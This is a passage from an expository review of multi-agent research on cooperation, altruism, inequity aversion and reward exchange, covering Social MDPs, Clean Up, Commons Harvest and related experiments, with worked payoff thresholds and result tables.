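Exchange is the only interaction that both agents must want. In an example from Tejwani and colleagues, the yellow robot needs an axe that is closer to the red robot, and the red robot needs a log that is closer to the yellow one. Each carries the nearby object to a meeting point, they swap, and each then finishes its own task. The robots do this without being given a rule for swapping or an example of a swap.

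To apply the formula, suppose that a robot loses 3 points by carrying the other's object and gains 8 by getting its own object early. If both carry, each gains 5. If only one does, it loses 3 and the other gains 8. This is another prisoner's dilemma. A robot that carries always loses 3 and gives the other 8, so both thresholds are 3/8. A robot with a fixed weight above 3/8 would carry the object whatever the other did.

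Tejwani and colleagues describe an exchanging agent as helping weakly, because it adds only a small multiple $n$ of the other's task reward to its own. With $n = 0.1$, carrying would be worth 0.8 points to a robot, so it would refuse. But the formula in their table also adds the whole of R₂. The table has no exchange term at level 1, so the simplest reading is that a level-2 robot expects its level-1 partner to have only a task reward. On this reading, the robot's weight on its partner's task reward is $1 + n$, so carrying is worth 8.8 points to it, and exchange is slightly more generous than cooperation.

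An exchange differs from a gift because the robot must think that its partner wants to exchange too. If it starts by treating the five interactions and the absence of a social goal as equally likely, it puts the chance of exchange at 1/6. Carrying is then worth about 1.5 points, which is less than the penalty for carrying, so both robots wait and no exchange begins. Each would have to be at least 34 per cent sure that the other wanted to exchange. If the penalty were only 1 point, both would set off at once, and each would see the other coming. Tejwani and colleagues expect the robots to discover each other's willingness by attempting the exchange, and to go back to their own tasks if the other doesn't cooperate.

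### Could people recognise the interactions?

To test the definitions, Tejwani and colleagues put the two robots on a ten-by-ten grid with a tree, a construction site, an axe, a log and a water bucket. Each robot had one of the five social goals or none, and the pair had either the same physical goal or different ones, which makes $6 \times 6 \times 2 = 72$ scenarios. Twelve people watched a video of each scenario and rated, from 0 to 100, how confident they were that it showed each of the five interactions. They saw the labels without definitions, so they had to rely on the words' ordinary meanings. The table shows how often the intended label got the highest rating.

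| Interaction | People | Extended Social MDP | Inverse planning | Visual cues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation | 93% | 85% | 76% | 46% |
| Conflict | 95% | 85% | 78% | 43% |
| Competition | 62% | 47% | 26% | 13% |
| Coercion | 72% | 65% | 28% | 16% |
| Exchange | 88% | 81% | 20% | 8% |
| Overall | 82.3% | 72.6% | 45.7% | 25.2% |

People's results are good evidence that the planner produces recognisable behaviour, since guessing would score 20 per cent. The comparison between the models is less informative, because the extended Social MDP was again interpreting robots that used its own planning method, while the inverse planner can represent only helping and hindering. The inverse planner did nearly as well as the extended model on cooperation and conflict, and much of its low overall score comes from interactions it was not built to represent.

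The definitions may also explain why competition was the hardest to recognise. At level 1, competition and conflict have the same reward, so behaviour alone can't distinguish them. At level 2, a competitor that is sure of the other's intentions has the same reward as either a cooperator or an agent in conflict, so it may act differently only while it is unsure. In one scenario, people recognised that the robots were not interacting socially, but the model assigned a probability of about 60 per cent to competition.

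### When the interaction depends on the other's goal

An agent in the extended model has one kind of interaction with another agent, whatever the other is trying to do. A helpful robot would therefore help someone do something harmful. *Zero-Shot Linear Combinations of Grounded Social Interactions with Linear Social MDPs* (Tejwani, Kuo and colleagues, 2023) removed this restriction by attaching each interaction to a goal. The paper gives the example of a robot that would help someone get dressed, stop them from falling and be willing to exchange stories in the meantime.

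Each agent in a Linear Social MDP has a list of pairs, each made up of an interaction $\xi$ and a physical goal $g$ that the other agent might be pursuing. In the notation used here, its reward is

$$R_i^{\,l}=r_i+\sum_{(\xi,\,g)}P(g_j=g)\;\mathbb{E}\big[\xi(g_i,g,\tilde\xi_{ji})\big]-c(a_i)$$

The probability $P(g_j=g)$ is agent $i$'s current belief that the other agent is pursuing goal $g$. The expectation averages the social term from the first table over the other agent's possible goals. Suppose a robot wants to cooperate with the other agent when that agent waters the tree, and to oppose it when it puts logs on the fire. If the robot is 80 per cent sure that the other agent is heading for the tree, it adds 0.8 times that agent's reward for watering and subtracts 0.2 times its reward for the fire. If the other agent then turns towards the fire, the robot's belief changes and it switches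 from helping to obstructing, without anyone resetting a weight.

The experiments used another ten-by-ten grid, with a log and a water can that the robots could use to water the tree, feed a fire or saw wood. Each robot had two physical goals. The yellow robot had at most one social interaction and the red robot at most two, which made 180 scenarios. Tejwani and colleagues describe one of them in detail, in which the yellow robot competes over one goal while the red robot wants to exchange for an object and to cooperate on another goal. They ran it three times from the same starting position:

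- With yellow at level 1 and red at level 0, yellow takes the water to the tree while red pushes the wood. When red comes near, yellow briefly competes by hurrying the water away.
- With yellow at level 2 and red at level 1, they cooperate. Red tries to exchange objects, and yellow recognises that red can be cooperative.
- With yellow at level 3 and red at level 2, yellow thinks that red is constantly responding to it. There is more cooperation but also more conflict towards the end.

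Tejwani and colleagues attribute the change between the first two runs to deeper social reasoning. Part of the change follows from how they define competition, in which the social term is −r₂ at level 1 but R₂ at level 2 if the other agent is cooperating or exchanging. The social term in the yellow robot's reward therefore changes sign once it infers that red is friendly, so it doesn't have to discover that cooperation benefits it. Both robots also move up a level from one run to the next, so the runs can't separate the effect of yellow's reasoning from that of red's.

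Deeper reasoning takes much longer to compute. On a single graphics card, level 1 took about 40 seconds and level 3 about 10 minutes. A state consists of eight coordinates, two for each robot and two for each object, and each coordinate has ten possible values. This makes 100 million possible states (the paper's figure is a billion), and a third object would multiply the number by 100. Tejwani and colleagues concede that the method would struggle to keep up with a live interaction.

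Twelve new participants watched videos cut off at a quarter, half and three-quarters of their length, and then the full video. Each time, they chose one of five interactions. They identified cooperation, conflict and coercion about 80 per cent of the time, competition 68 per cent and exchange 67 per cent. The Linear Social MDP was within a few points of them on most interactions, and averaged 72 per cent over all five, compared with 75 per cent for the participants. Inverse planning averaged 53 per cent, and a neural network trained on the robots' positions averaged 30 per cent. A breakdown by physical goal on the project's website, *Linear Social MDP*, shows that the model's accuracy on competition ranged from 60 per cent for sawing to 72 per cent for the fire, while people's accuracy hardly varied.

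These participants recognised exchange much less often than those in the earlier test, who did so 88 per cent of the time. The tasks were different, and a robot that trades over one goal while pursuing two others is presumably harder to interpret. Recognition of coercion rose from 72 to 81 per cent, but this time the participants saw examples of every interaction first, so they may have learned what the researchers meant by "coercion".

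### Coercion without threats and exchange without promises

In Robert Nozick's 1969 account, the best known in philosophy, coercion works through threats. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion*, one person tells another that they will bring about an unwelcome consequence if the other takes a certain action. The other believes this and refrains, at least partly to avoid the consequence. A robot in a Social MDP can't make such a threat because it can't tell the other agent anything. It obstructs the other agent by getting in its way, which doesn't give that agent a new reason to choose differently.

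Tejwani and colleagues say explicitly that they mean physical coercion. This usage has a long tradition. Aquinas counted dragging someone by force as coercion, and some recent philosophers also include direct force, although most follow Nozick. But Tejwani and colleagues also want coercion to cover forcing an agent to *perform* an action, and physical force is usually a poor way to do that. A robot can keep another away from the tree by standing in its path, but that won't make it carry a log to the construction site. The philosopher David Miller, whose view appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion*, would call blocking the robot's path prevention and reserve "coercion" for inducing a particular action.

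Competition is the closest thing to a threat in the definitions, because a competitor switches from helping to hindering if the other agent turns hostile. An agent that understood this would have a reason to stay friendly. But the competitor can't announce its policy, and it can't choose whether to carry it out, because its reward changes as soon as its beliefs do.

A reward function also lacks the comparison that separates a threat from an offer. In the standard account, a threat makes someone worse off than some baseline if they refuse, and an offer doesn't. An armed robber and a travel agent both ask for money, but someone who refuses the travel agent only goes without a holiday. Philosophers disagree about whether the baseline is what would normally happen or what ought to happen. In one of Nozick's cases, a slave owner who beats a slave every day proposes to skip a beating if the slave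 does some task. This is an offer if the baseline is an ordinary day, but a threat if the baseline is how people ought to be treated. The social terms contain no baseline. Taking away another robot's axe and refusing to hand over one's own may lower that robot's score by the same amount, and if so, they have the same effect on the agent's social term.

Exchange has a similar gap. In the example with the axe and the log, both robots arrive at the meeting point together. Suppose instead that the yellow robot has to deliver the log first. Once the red robot has the log, it still loses 3 points by bringing the axe and gains nothing for its own task. Hobbes saw the same difficulty in contracts, writing that whoever performs first "has no assurance the other will perform after". His solution was a state with the power to punish people who break their agreements.

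The extended model avoids the problem by making both robots generous. With a weight of more than 3/8 on the yellow robot's reward, the red robot brings the axe because it values the yellow robot's gain. It would have done so without receiving the log, provided that it still thought the yellow robot wanted to trade. The model has no term for a debt. If the red robot's generosity depended on $n$ alone, as in Tejwani and colleagues' description, it would keep the log and leave. People often trade with strangers whose welfare matters little to them, and a model of such trades would need promises or penalties, which a later section considers.

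### Is the list of five complete?

Tejwani and colleagues cite no source for the list of five itself, and sociologists have never agreed on one. An introductory textbook, LibreTexts' *Types of Social Interaction*, also lists five, but has accommodation in place of coercion. In their 1921 sociology textbook, Robert Park and Ernest Burgess listed four processes: competition, conflict, accommodation and assimilation. *Social Relations and Social Interaction* discusses a proposal by their colleague E. C. Hayes to replace these with thirteen. Accommodation, in which rivals settle on an arrangement they can accept, would be a useful test for a Social MDP. For example, two robots that need the same watering can might take turns, but each would have to hand it over expecting to get it back.

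In the paper on Linear Social MDPs, Tejwani and colleagues call the content and size of the basic set a fundamental unknown, and note that the model may not cover everything people would recognise as helping. Some of the gaps follow from the model's assumptions. Because every agent can see the whole state of the world, nobody can help by telling another where the axe is. Agents also can't change one another's goals, so they can't persuade someone to drop a bad idea, and a coercer can block another agent's goal but can't make the agent give it up.

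The model also assumes that every agent knows the full set of possible physical and social goals, which the researchers wrote themselves for the experiments. A person in a real kitchen might be fetching water for a dog, but a robot that knew only about trees, fires and saws would have to explain the person's movements by one of those three. Since the interaction depends on the goal, the robot could obstruct someone it would have helped had it known the real goal.

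## Does rewarding agents for others' success make them cooperate?

Learning agents often cooperate more when they gain from one another's rewards. But the weight on others' rewards has to be large enough for the particular game. The agents still have to discover cooperation by trial and error, and a very large weight can make that harder. When they do cooperate, some agents may do the work while others collect the rewards.

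### How much weight is enough?

In the prisoner's dilemma used so far, an agent cooperates whatever the other does once its social weight exceeds 2/3. Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) express thresholds of this kind as the share of its own reward that an agent can keep. In their scheme, reward exchange, the agents make a binding agreement before they play. Each keeps a proportion $s$ of its environment reward and divides the rest equally among the other $n-1$ agents, so agent $i$ ends up with

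$$r_i' = s\,r_i + \frac{1-s}{n-1}\sum_{j\ne i} r_j$$

The self-interest level of a game is the largest $s$ that still makes cooperation the best choice whatever the others do. Dividing the formula by $s$ shows that agents who exchange rewards act as if they had a social weight of

$$w = \frac{1-s}{(n-1)\,s}$$

With two agents, a weight of 2/3 corresponds to $s = 0.6$, which is therefore the self-interest level of our prisoner's dilemma. At that level, an agent that exploits a cooperator keeps 60 per cent of its 5 points, or 3, the same as it would get from mutual cooperation. An agent that cooperates with a defector receives 40 per cent of the defector's 5 points, or 2, which is more than it would get from mutual defection. Willis and colleagues find a self-interest level of 3/4 for their own prisoner's dilemma, where exploiting a cooperator earns 4 points instead of 5.

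Reward exchange changes the rewards agents receive, whereas altruism changes only what they maximise. Two selfish agents would both sign the agreement in the prisoner's dilemma, because it raises each one's reward from 1 to 3. They would need a way to enforce it and a reward that both value equally. A selfish agent would refuse in some games, such as Chicken, where each player prefers to stand firm if the other gives way. An agent that expects the other to give way has no reason to give up any of its own reward to make that happen.

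The same method works for a public good. Suppose that each unit an agent contributes returns $g$ to every one of the $n$ agents, including the contributor, with $g$ below 1 and $ng$ above 1. Contributing a unit lowers the agent's own reward by $1-g$ and raises each of the others' by $g$. If the agent's social reward adds up the others' rewards, contributing is worthwhile when $w(n-1)g > 1-g$, or

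$$w > \frac{1-g}{(n-1)\,g}$$

If the social reward contains the others' *average* reward, the factor $n-1$ disappears and the threshold is $(1-g)/g$. Under reward exchange, contributing is worthwhile when $s$ is below $g$, so the self-interest level is $g$. The table uses the two returns from the public-goods experiment that Levine examined.

| Return to each agent | Number of agents | Threshold, others' rewards summed | Threshold, others' rewards averaged | Self-interest level |
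|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4 | 0.78 | 2.33 | 0.3 |
| 0.3 | 10 | 0.26 | 2.33 | 0.3 |
| 0.75 | 4 | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.75 |
| 0.75 | 10 | 0.04 | 0.33 | 0.75 |

With summed rewards, an altruist is more willing to contribute in a larger group because each unit helps more agents, whereas group size makes no difference with averaged rewards. At a return of 0.3 in a group of ten, the threshold is nine times higher with averaging than with summing. The table also shows why Levine's model predicts contributions only at the higher return. An altruist in that model places a weight of about 0.13 on a random stranger, which exceeds the summed thresholds in the last two rows but not in the first two.

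The self-interest level can also overstate how hard it is to get large groups to cooperate. Willis and colleagues extend their prisoner's dilemma to $n$ players, in which a defector gains 1 point and a cooperator gives the others 3 points in total. The self-interest level falls from 3/4 with two players to 3/5 with three and 1/4 with ten, because each agent has to divide one reward among more recipients. But the weight each agent needs to put on each other agent's reward stays at 1/3 of the weight on its own.

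If the players stand in a ring and each one's cooperation benefits only one neighbour, they can do better by choosing whom to share rewards with than by sharing equally with everyone. Under equal sharing, most of the reward given away would go to players who have no effect on the giver. When players choose, each gives a quarter of its reward to the neighbour whose cooperation it depends on and keeps three quarters, however large the ring is.

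Exchanging rewards equally cannot determine which agent should do what. Willis and colleagues describe a three-player game in which the total reward is highest when exactly two players cooperate. If each player keeps 3/5 of its own reward, all three of the best outcomes are stable, but the exchange does not determine which player should defect. Both standard test games for learning agents have some of this difficulty.

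### Clean Up and Commons Harvest

*Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) introduced the two games, Cleanup and Harvest. In both, agents move around a grid and earn 1 point for each apple they eat. Each agent sees only the 15-by-15 area around it.

Clean Up is a public-goods dilemma in which apples grow in an orchard that depends on a river some distance away. Waste collects in the river and slows the growth of apples, which stops when waste covers 40 per cent of the water. An agent can clean the river, but it earns nothing for doing so and can't eat apples while it is there. All the agents gain if one of them cleans, but each earns more if another does it.

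In Commons Harvest, apples grow back faster when there are other apples nearby. In the original rules, a bare spot with at least three apples within two steps of it produces a new one after about 20 time steps on average. With only one apple nearby, the wait is about 200 time steps, and with none the spot stays bare for good. An agent that eats the last apple in a patch gains a point at once, but everybody loses the patch. Agents therefore cooperate by leaving some apples uneaten, rather than by cleaning a river as in Clean Up.

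Agents in the original versions can also fine each other. The agent that imposes the fine loses 1 point and its target loses 50. To check that the games were social dilemmas, Hughes and colleagues trained some agents to cooperate and others to defect, then compared what an extra agent of each kind would earn.

Researchers still use these games. Xu and colleagues test their fair objective in Clean Up, and *OpenSocialJax* (2026) adds open-ended versions of both games. None of the frontier AI models it tests fully resolves either dilemma. Some begin to free-ride in the cleaning game, and one wrote that it could "rely on other agents' cleanup while focusing on harvesting". The agents see only their own apples, so they may attribute a good harvest to their harvesting rather than to the cleaning that made it possible.

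### Measuring the threshold by training

Neither game has a payoff table from which to calculate a self-interest level, so Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, estimate it by training agents. They begin with one selfish agent and add others until the game is full, which usually leaves the group behaving selfishly. They then continue the training in stages, making the agents exchange a little more reward at each one. The estimate is the largest $s$ at which the group's total reward is statistically no worse than the best they measured. The test is demanding because the agents usually start out selfish, and the incentive has to be strong enough to change this behaviour.

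The experiments used seven agents and five training runs for each game. Without any exchange of rewards, groups of two to four managed the apples in Commons Harvest well, but groups of five or more ate them all. When seven agents kept 33 per cent of their own rewards, the average total reward was 295; it rose to 540 at 29 per cent and then levelled off. In Clean Up, the total rose from 3,646 at 33 per cent to 4,173 at 29 per cent and 4,613 at 25 per cent. Willis and colleagues therefore put the self-interest level of Commons Harvest between 0.29 and 0.33 and that of Clean Up between 0.25 and 0.29.

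An agent that keeps 29 per cent of its reward and splits the rest equally among six others gives each of them only about 12 per cent. In terms of the social weight, the threshold is between 1/3 and 0.4 in Commons Harvest and between 0.4 and 0.5 in Clean Up, both lower than the 2/3 needed in our prisoner's dilemma. The difference between the two games is less secure than it looks from these ranges. Willis and colleagues rejected 29 per cent for Clean Up because it gave a p-value of 0.06 and they had set the cut-off at 0.1. With the more common cut-off of 0.05, both games would have had the same estimate.

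These estimates describe what the agents learned to do, which may be well short of the best possible. In Commons Harvest, one agent alone earned more than seven cooperating agents earned in total. If the seven had shared all rewards equally, each would have earned more if six of them had stayed out of the way and done nothing.

In a third game, Externality Mushrooms, selfish agents failed to cooperate because they hadn't learned what served them best, rather than because their interests conflicted. Red mushrooms reward only the agent that eats them, while green ones give a larger reward that everyone shares. Eating a mushroom makes more of the same colour grow, so even a selfish agent does better in the long run by eating green. Selfish agents that started in the full group ate almost nothing but red, as they might in a social dilemma, while those that started alone and were joined by others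 over time learned to eat green. Exchanging rewards didn't help this second group, and if anything slightly lowered the total reward.

Sharing more reward than necessary can also slow learning. When Willis and colleagues trained new agents in Clean Up and Commons Harvest, those at the self-interest level did better than those that shared everything equally. One likely reason is noise. Peysakhovich and Lerer point out that including others' rewards makes an agent's learning signal more variable when the agent has little influence on those rewards. If seven agents' rewards vary independently and by the same amount, the variance of an agent's social reward is seven times that of its own reward at $w = 1$, but only about twice at $w = 0.4$. A group reward can also produce "lazy agents", which learn to do nothing because they are rewarded for the others' work anyway.

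### Getting stuck on the safe choice

Some groups fail to cooperate even though nobody would gain by defecting on a cooperator. In the Stag Hunt, selfish agents who both hunt have no reason to stop, but if they doubt each other even a little, both may choose the safe option of gathering mushrooms.

Using Peysakhovich and Lerer's payoffs, we can work out how much doubt an agent can tolerate. A joint hunt gives 2 points, gathering 1 and hunting alone $x$, which is below 1. An agent with weight $w$ should hunt if it puts the chance of its partner hunting above

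$$\frac{1-x}{(2-x)(1+w)}$$

If a lone hunter loses 2 points, a selfish agent will hunt only if it is more than 75 per cent sure that its partner will too. At $w = 1$, the threshold falls to 37.5 per cent, because the agent also counts what its partner would lose by hunting alone. Once the agent starts to hunt, its partner sees this and becomes more confident too.

Peysakhovich and Lerer trained pairs of agents with weights of 0 or 1 and varied the penalty for hunting alone. Making one agent altruistic helped almost as much as making both so. In groups of five, one altruist greatly improved the group's chances of hunting if it was in the centre and the other four played only with it, but made little difference if everyone played with everyone.

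Even groups made up entirely of altruists coordinated poorly in the weak-link game, where five players choose how much effort to make and the lowest effort determines the reward for all of them. An agent that works harder than the laziest member makes itself worse off and helps nobody, so valuing the others' rewards gives it no reason to make the extra effort.

The pattern was similar in games played on a grid, but exploration mattered more. In one game, plants were worth 1 point to whoever picked them young and 2 points to both agents if someone picked them ripe. A single altruist helped here, since an agent moving at random often finds ripe plants and its partner easily learns to wait. A single altruist helped very little in a version of the Stag Hunt where the stag chased the nearest agent. The stag usually caught that agent alone, so even an altruist learned to keep away. In another version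 the stag ran from the agents, and they never learned to hunt because they hardly ever reached it together by chance.

### Guilt and envy as early warnings

Hughes and colleagues gave agents inequity aversion instead of a fixed weight. They call the dislike of being ahead guilt and the dislike of being behind envy. Two agents rarely eat apples at the same moment, so differences between their rewards at each step would mostly reflect timing. The agents therefore compare running totals in which older rewards fade. Each agent can see everybody's total, an assumption that the next section drops.

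In Clean Up, groups of five selfish agents failed to provide the public good. When all five agents were prone to guilt, two of them regularly cleaned large amounts of waste and the group's total reward was high. Envy didn't help, because an envious agent can fine a free-rider, but the free-rider can't tell from the fine that it should clean the river.

The results were reversed in Commons Harvest. Guilt helped only a little, while one envious agent among five was enough to make the harvest sustainable. The envious agent fined others that took too much, so they learned to hold back. The group ate far more apples, but the fines cancelled out much of the gain.

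The penalties worked partly by making the consequences of an action easier to learn. An agent that strips a patch of apples suffers for it hundreds of steps later, when it can hardly connect the loss with its action, whereas guilt or a fine arrives at once. When Hughes and colleagues delayed the penalties, the benefit disappeared. A change in preferences alone would not explain this, because the delayed penalty was for the same inequality. We also can't compare the best-performing guilt parameter, 0.05, directly with the 0.4 needed in the prisoner's dilemma, because the fading totals count each apple for many steps, which makes the penalty for one extra apple larger than the parameter suggests.

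Agents can reach a sustainable harvest without learning restraint. Some versions of the game have a beam that temporarily removes an agent from play. *Gossip Agents* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which selfish agents first ate everything and then learned to use the beam on each other. The apples recovered because fewer agents were left to eat them.

### Groups of altruists

McKee and colleagues tested whether a group of complete altruists does best, using Clean Up and HarvestPatch, a version of Commons Harvest with separate patches. Their agents have the target angles described earlier, from 0° (all the reward for themselves) through 45° (an equal split) to 90° (everything for the others). Each population had 30 agents, which played in random groups of five. In some populations all the agents had the same target, and in others the targets varied around an average.

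The table gives the average total reward, with equality in brackets. Equality is 1 if everyone earns the same and 0 if one agent gets everything.

| Population | HarvestPatch | Clean Up |
|---|---|---|
| All at 0° | 588 (0.90) | −10 (0.16) |
| All at 45° | 666 (0.97) | 1 (0.54) |
| All at 90° | 1,553 (0.29) | 564 (0.41) |
| Mixed, average 45° | 764 (0.95) | 6 (0.38) |
| Mixed, average 60° | 861 (0.91) | 319 (0.64) |
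| Mixed, average 75° | 1,168 (0.76) | 1,939 (0.87) |

The uniform altruists produced the highest total reward in HarvestPatch, but a few of them received most of it, so the total alone is a misleading measure of the population's success. Most agents neglected their own task and worked to increase the others' reward. A small number specialised in eating apples, because some agents had to receive the reward that the others were trying to give.

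Altruistic agents can have trouble when each defers to the other. Suppose two agents can each reach for an apple or leave it. If both reach, each gets it half the time, and if both leave it, it rots. Let $w$ be the weight each agent puts on the other's reward, relative to its own. An agent whose partner reaches for the apple gets a social reward of $w$ by leaving it and $(1+w)/2$ by reaching too. If $w$ is below 1, it prefers to reach, so the apple is never wasted. If $w$ is above 1, it prefers to give way, but if both give way they lose the apple. Unless they can agree on who takes it, the symmetric equilibrium is for each to reach with probability $2/(1+w)$. At $w = 3$ each reaches half the time, and a quarter of the apples rot. McKee and colleagues quote a 1978 book in which the psychologists Kelley and Thibaut described the same problem, observing that when one person is acting for the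 other's benefit, the other often does better by simply pursuing their own outcome.

McKee and colleagues conclude that diversity solves the problem, because agents in mixed populations learn more general policies, whereas uniform altruists specialise. The mixed populations with an average of 75° combined high totals with fairly equal rewards. But the experiment had no uniform population at 75°, so the improvement may come from the less extreme target rather than from diversity. The two kinds of population can be compared at the same average only at 45°, where mixing made little difference. Among the mixed populations, a wider spread of targets helped somewhat in HarvestPatch when the average was high, and had no clear effect in Clean Up.

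The evidence that the target changes behaviour is stronger. In the mixed populations that McKee and colleagues examined closely, agents with higher targets more often spared the last apple in a patch and kept further away from other agents. In Clean Up, these agents removed more waste and set off for the river while apples were still in view.

Even in a group that functions well, one agent may do all the work that earns no reward. After training with reward exchange in Clean Up, one of the seven agents in a recording by Willis and colleagues had become a full-time cleaner that ate no apples. If every agent keeps 25 per cent of its reward and splits the rest equally among the others, and the other six eat equally, the cleaner still receives 12.5 per cent of the total, compared with 14.6 per cent for each of the others. With social weights of the same size but no exchange, the same division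 of labour would leave the cleaner with nothing from the environment, although its social reward might be high.

### Adding a concern for equal returns

Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, tried to share the work more evenly by combining altruism with fairness. For two agents, their formula is

$$u_i = \big(q\,R_i^{\,\rho} + (1-q)\,R_j^{\,\rho}\big)^{1/\rho}$$

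The number $q$ is the weight an agent puts on itself. At $\rho = 1$, the formula gives a fixed social weight of $(1-q)/q$. At lower values of $\rho$, a point matters more when it goes to the agent that has less. The formula is closely related to Cox and Sadiraj's formula for curved altruism.

$R_i$ and $R_j$ are returns, the discounted sums of the rewards each agent collects from a given moment on. Hughes and colleagues' agents use rewards from the recent past, while these use future rewards. This difference matters a lot when the formula is curved. Wei and colleagues used $q = 0.3$ and $\rho = 0.2$ in Clean Up. If they had applied the formula to each step's reward, an agent that ate an apple while the other ate nothing would have received $0.3^5$, or about 0.002 points. Two agents that ate at the same moment would have received 1 each, so they would have learned to eat at the same time.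 Applying the formula to returns lets them eat at different times.

Wei and colleagues ran the experiment with two agents in a harder version of Clean Up, where half of all attempts to clean failed. They ran each method ten times. The table compares their method with inequity aversion, agents that maximise the group's total reward, and selfish agents.

| Agents | Total reward per step | Equality of rewards | Equality of cleaning | Runs in which both cleaned |
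|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altruism and fairness | 0.31 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 9 of 10 |
| Inequity aversion | 0.14 | 0.60 | 0.22 | 2 of 10 |
| Group total | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0 | 0 of 10 |
| Selfish | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0 | 0 of 10 |

The agents that maximised the group total did almost as much cleaning as those with the new formula, but one agent did all of it and the other ate nearly all the apples. The same amount of cleaning also yielded about 40 per cent less reward than it did with the new formula. In the normal version of the game, where cleaning always works, both agents cleaned in 6 of 10 runs with the new formula.

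In Commons Harvest, agents using the new method earned 0.72 points per step, compared with 0.58 for agents rewarded for the group total, 0.49 for selfish agents and 0.43 for agents with inequity aversion. This comparison is weaker because every method used the same single random seed. Under all four methods, rewards were spread almost equally among the agents, so inequity aversion had little inequality to reduce.

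Wei and colleagues also varied the two parts of the formula, altruism and concern for equality, separately. More altruism led to more cleaning, but extreme altruism made both the rewards and the work much less equal, as it did in McKee and colleagues' experiment. More concern for equality spread the rewards and the work more evenly and hardly changed the amount of cleaning. In Commons Harvest, most of the benefit came from altruism.

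The chosen settings are more altruistic than the word "fairness" suggests. An agent with $q = 0.3$ and $\rho = 0.2$ that was free to divide 10 points would keep about 2.6 and give away 7.4. Its curved formula stops it from giving away everything, which may keep two such agents from endlessly giving way to each other. The comparison can't show how much the forward view contributed, because the methods also differ in how much weight they give the other agent. It casts some doubt on how far the earlier success of inequity aversion extends, since those agents barely outperformed selfish ones in Clean Up and did worse in Commons Harvest. However, there were only two of them, and they used a different learning algorithm. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* still uses Hughes and colleagues' agent as a baseline.

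### Altruists with selfish partners

Wei and colleagues tested their formula only in groups where every agent used it. An altruist can do very badly with a partner that has no regard for it, for example when it cooperates with a defector in the prisoner's dilemma.

In *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2023), Madhushani, Leibo and colleagues in effect trained agents to exploit this. They first used the linear formula to train four agents with SVO angles of −15°, 0°, 60° and 75°. The agents moved around a grid collecting tokens for cooperation or defection, then met to play a round of a familiar game whose outcome depended on their tokens. As intended, agents with higher angles collected a larger share of cooperative tokens. The researchers then trained a new, selfish agent against these four.

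In the Stag Hunt, the newcomer learned to cooperate with cooperators and defect against defectors. In Chicken, it learned to stand firm against agents that yielded and to yield to agents that stood firm. In the prisoner's dilemma, it defected against everyone.

The thresholds from the first section explain the last result, since the payoffs are the same as in our example. The angles of 60° and 75° correspond to weights of about 1.7 and 3.7, far above the 2/3 at which an agent cooperates with everyone. The other two weights are below the 1/4 at which it starts to cooperate. None of the four agents made its cooperation depend on how the newcomer behaved, so the newcomer lost nothing by defecting. Other angles would not have helped, because no fixed weight can make an agent cooperate with cooperators and defect against defectors in this game.

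Madhushani and colleagues hoped that training with such varied partners would prepare an agent for strangers. They scaled the scores in each test so that the worst agent got 0 and the best got 1. In the Stag Hunt, the agent trained with varied partners scored 0.88, and a similar agent trained with selfish partners scored 0.86. Training with selfish partners gave better results in Chicken (0.75 to 0.70) and the prisoner's dilemma (0.78 to 0.74).

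Agents prone to guilt can also be exploited. In Hughes and colleagues' experiments, they kept the river clean only when most of the group was prone to guilt, because a few guilty agents would clean while the others ate. Envious agents are harder to exploit because they fine those who get ahead, but the fines reduce everyone's rewards.

Peysakhovich and Lerer's case for making one's own agent altruistic holds only if the game resembles a Stag Hunt and the partner can learn. If the partner doesn't adapt, a selfish agent does better. Reward exchange offers some protection in other games, because an agent can get a share of the others' rewards only by giving up a share of its own.

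## Can an agent care about others whose rewards it cannot see?

Most of the learning agents in the previous section could see one another's true rewards, but agents outside a simulation can't. Rival carmakers, for example, have no reason to program their cars to tell one another what they are maximising.

An agent can infer another's goal by inverse planning, but this requires a list of possible goals and a lot of computation. Two other methods need less computation. The agent can estimate the reward it would have received in the other's place, which fails when the two agents want different things. Or it can ignore what the other agent wants and try to keep as many options as possible open to that agent, which fails when the options are useless.

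### Judging others by one's own rewards

In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, each agent sees during training what every other agent observes and does, but receives only its own reward. Agent $i$ trains a model $f_i$ to predict its own reward from what it observed, what it did and what it observed next. The training minimises the squared difference between the prediction and the reward that agent $i$ actually received. Agent $i$ then applies the same model to agent $j$'s experience:

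$$\hat r_{ij} = f_i(o_j,\,a_j,\,o_j')$$

Here $o_j$ is agent $j$'s observation, $a_j$ its action and $o_j'$ its next observation. Each observation is centred on its own agent, so the model receives similar input whether an apple is in front of agent $j$ or agent $i$. If agent $i$ has learned that eating an apple is worth 1 point, it credits agent $j$ with 1 point for eating one.

An agent that only cleans the river stops eating apples, and its model could get worse at predicting the reward for eating them. Each agent therefore stores up to 2,048 of its own past experiences with a nonzero reward and keeps training the model on them. The social term stays off for the first 20,000 steps, while the model is still unreliable.

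The estimates then replace the true rewards in a standard formula. The researchers tried pure benevolence (a positive weight on the others' average reward), the linear SVO formula and inequity aversion. The agents use running totals in which older rewards count for less, as in the work of Hughes and colleagues.

The simpler of two ways to include the social term is to add it to the agent's reward. The other method leaves the reward unchanged and changes how the agent learns from each action. The learning algorithm makes an action more likely if things went better than the agent expected, and less likely if they went worse. The second method adds a similar score for how things went for the others, calculated with the agent's own reward model and expectations.

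For inequity aversion, the first method, which puts the term in the reward, works much better. Getting ahead then lowers the agent's reward, so the agent learns to avoid it. Under the second method, being ahead only makes the others' scores count for more and the agent's own count for less, which gives the agent no direct reason to stop getting ahead.

The running totals have a weakness, because they count only what an agent has already earned. An agent that has just cleaned the river looks poor even though apples are about to grow for it. The researchers therefore tried adding a look-ahead term:

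$$x_{ij} = e_{ij} + k\,\gamma\,V_i(o_j')$$

The first term, $e_{ij}$, is agent $i$'s running total for agent $j$. $V_i(o_j')$ is the return that agent $i$ would expect from agent $j$'s new position, and the constant $k$ puts this return on the same scale as the running total.

### Sharing the work in Clean Up

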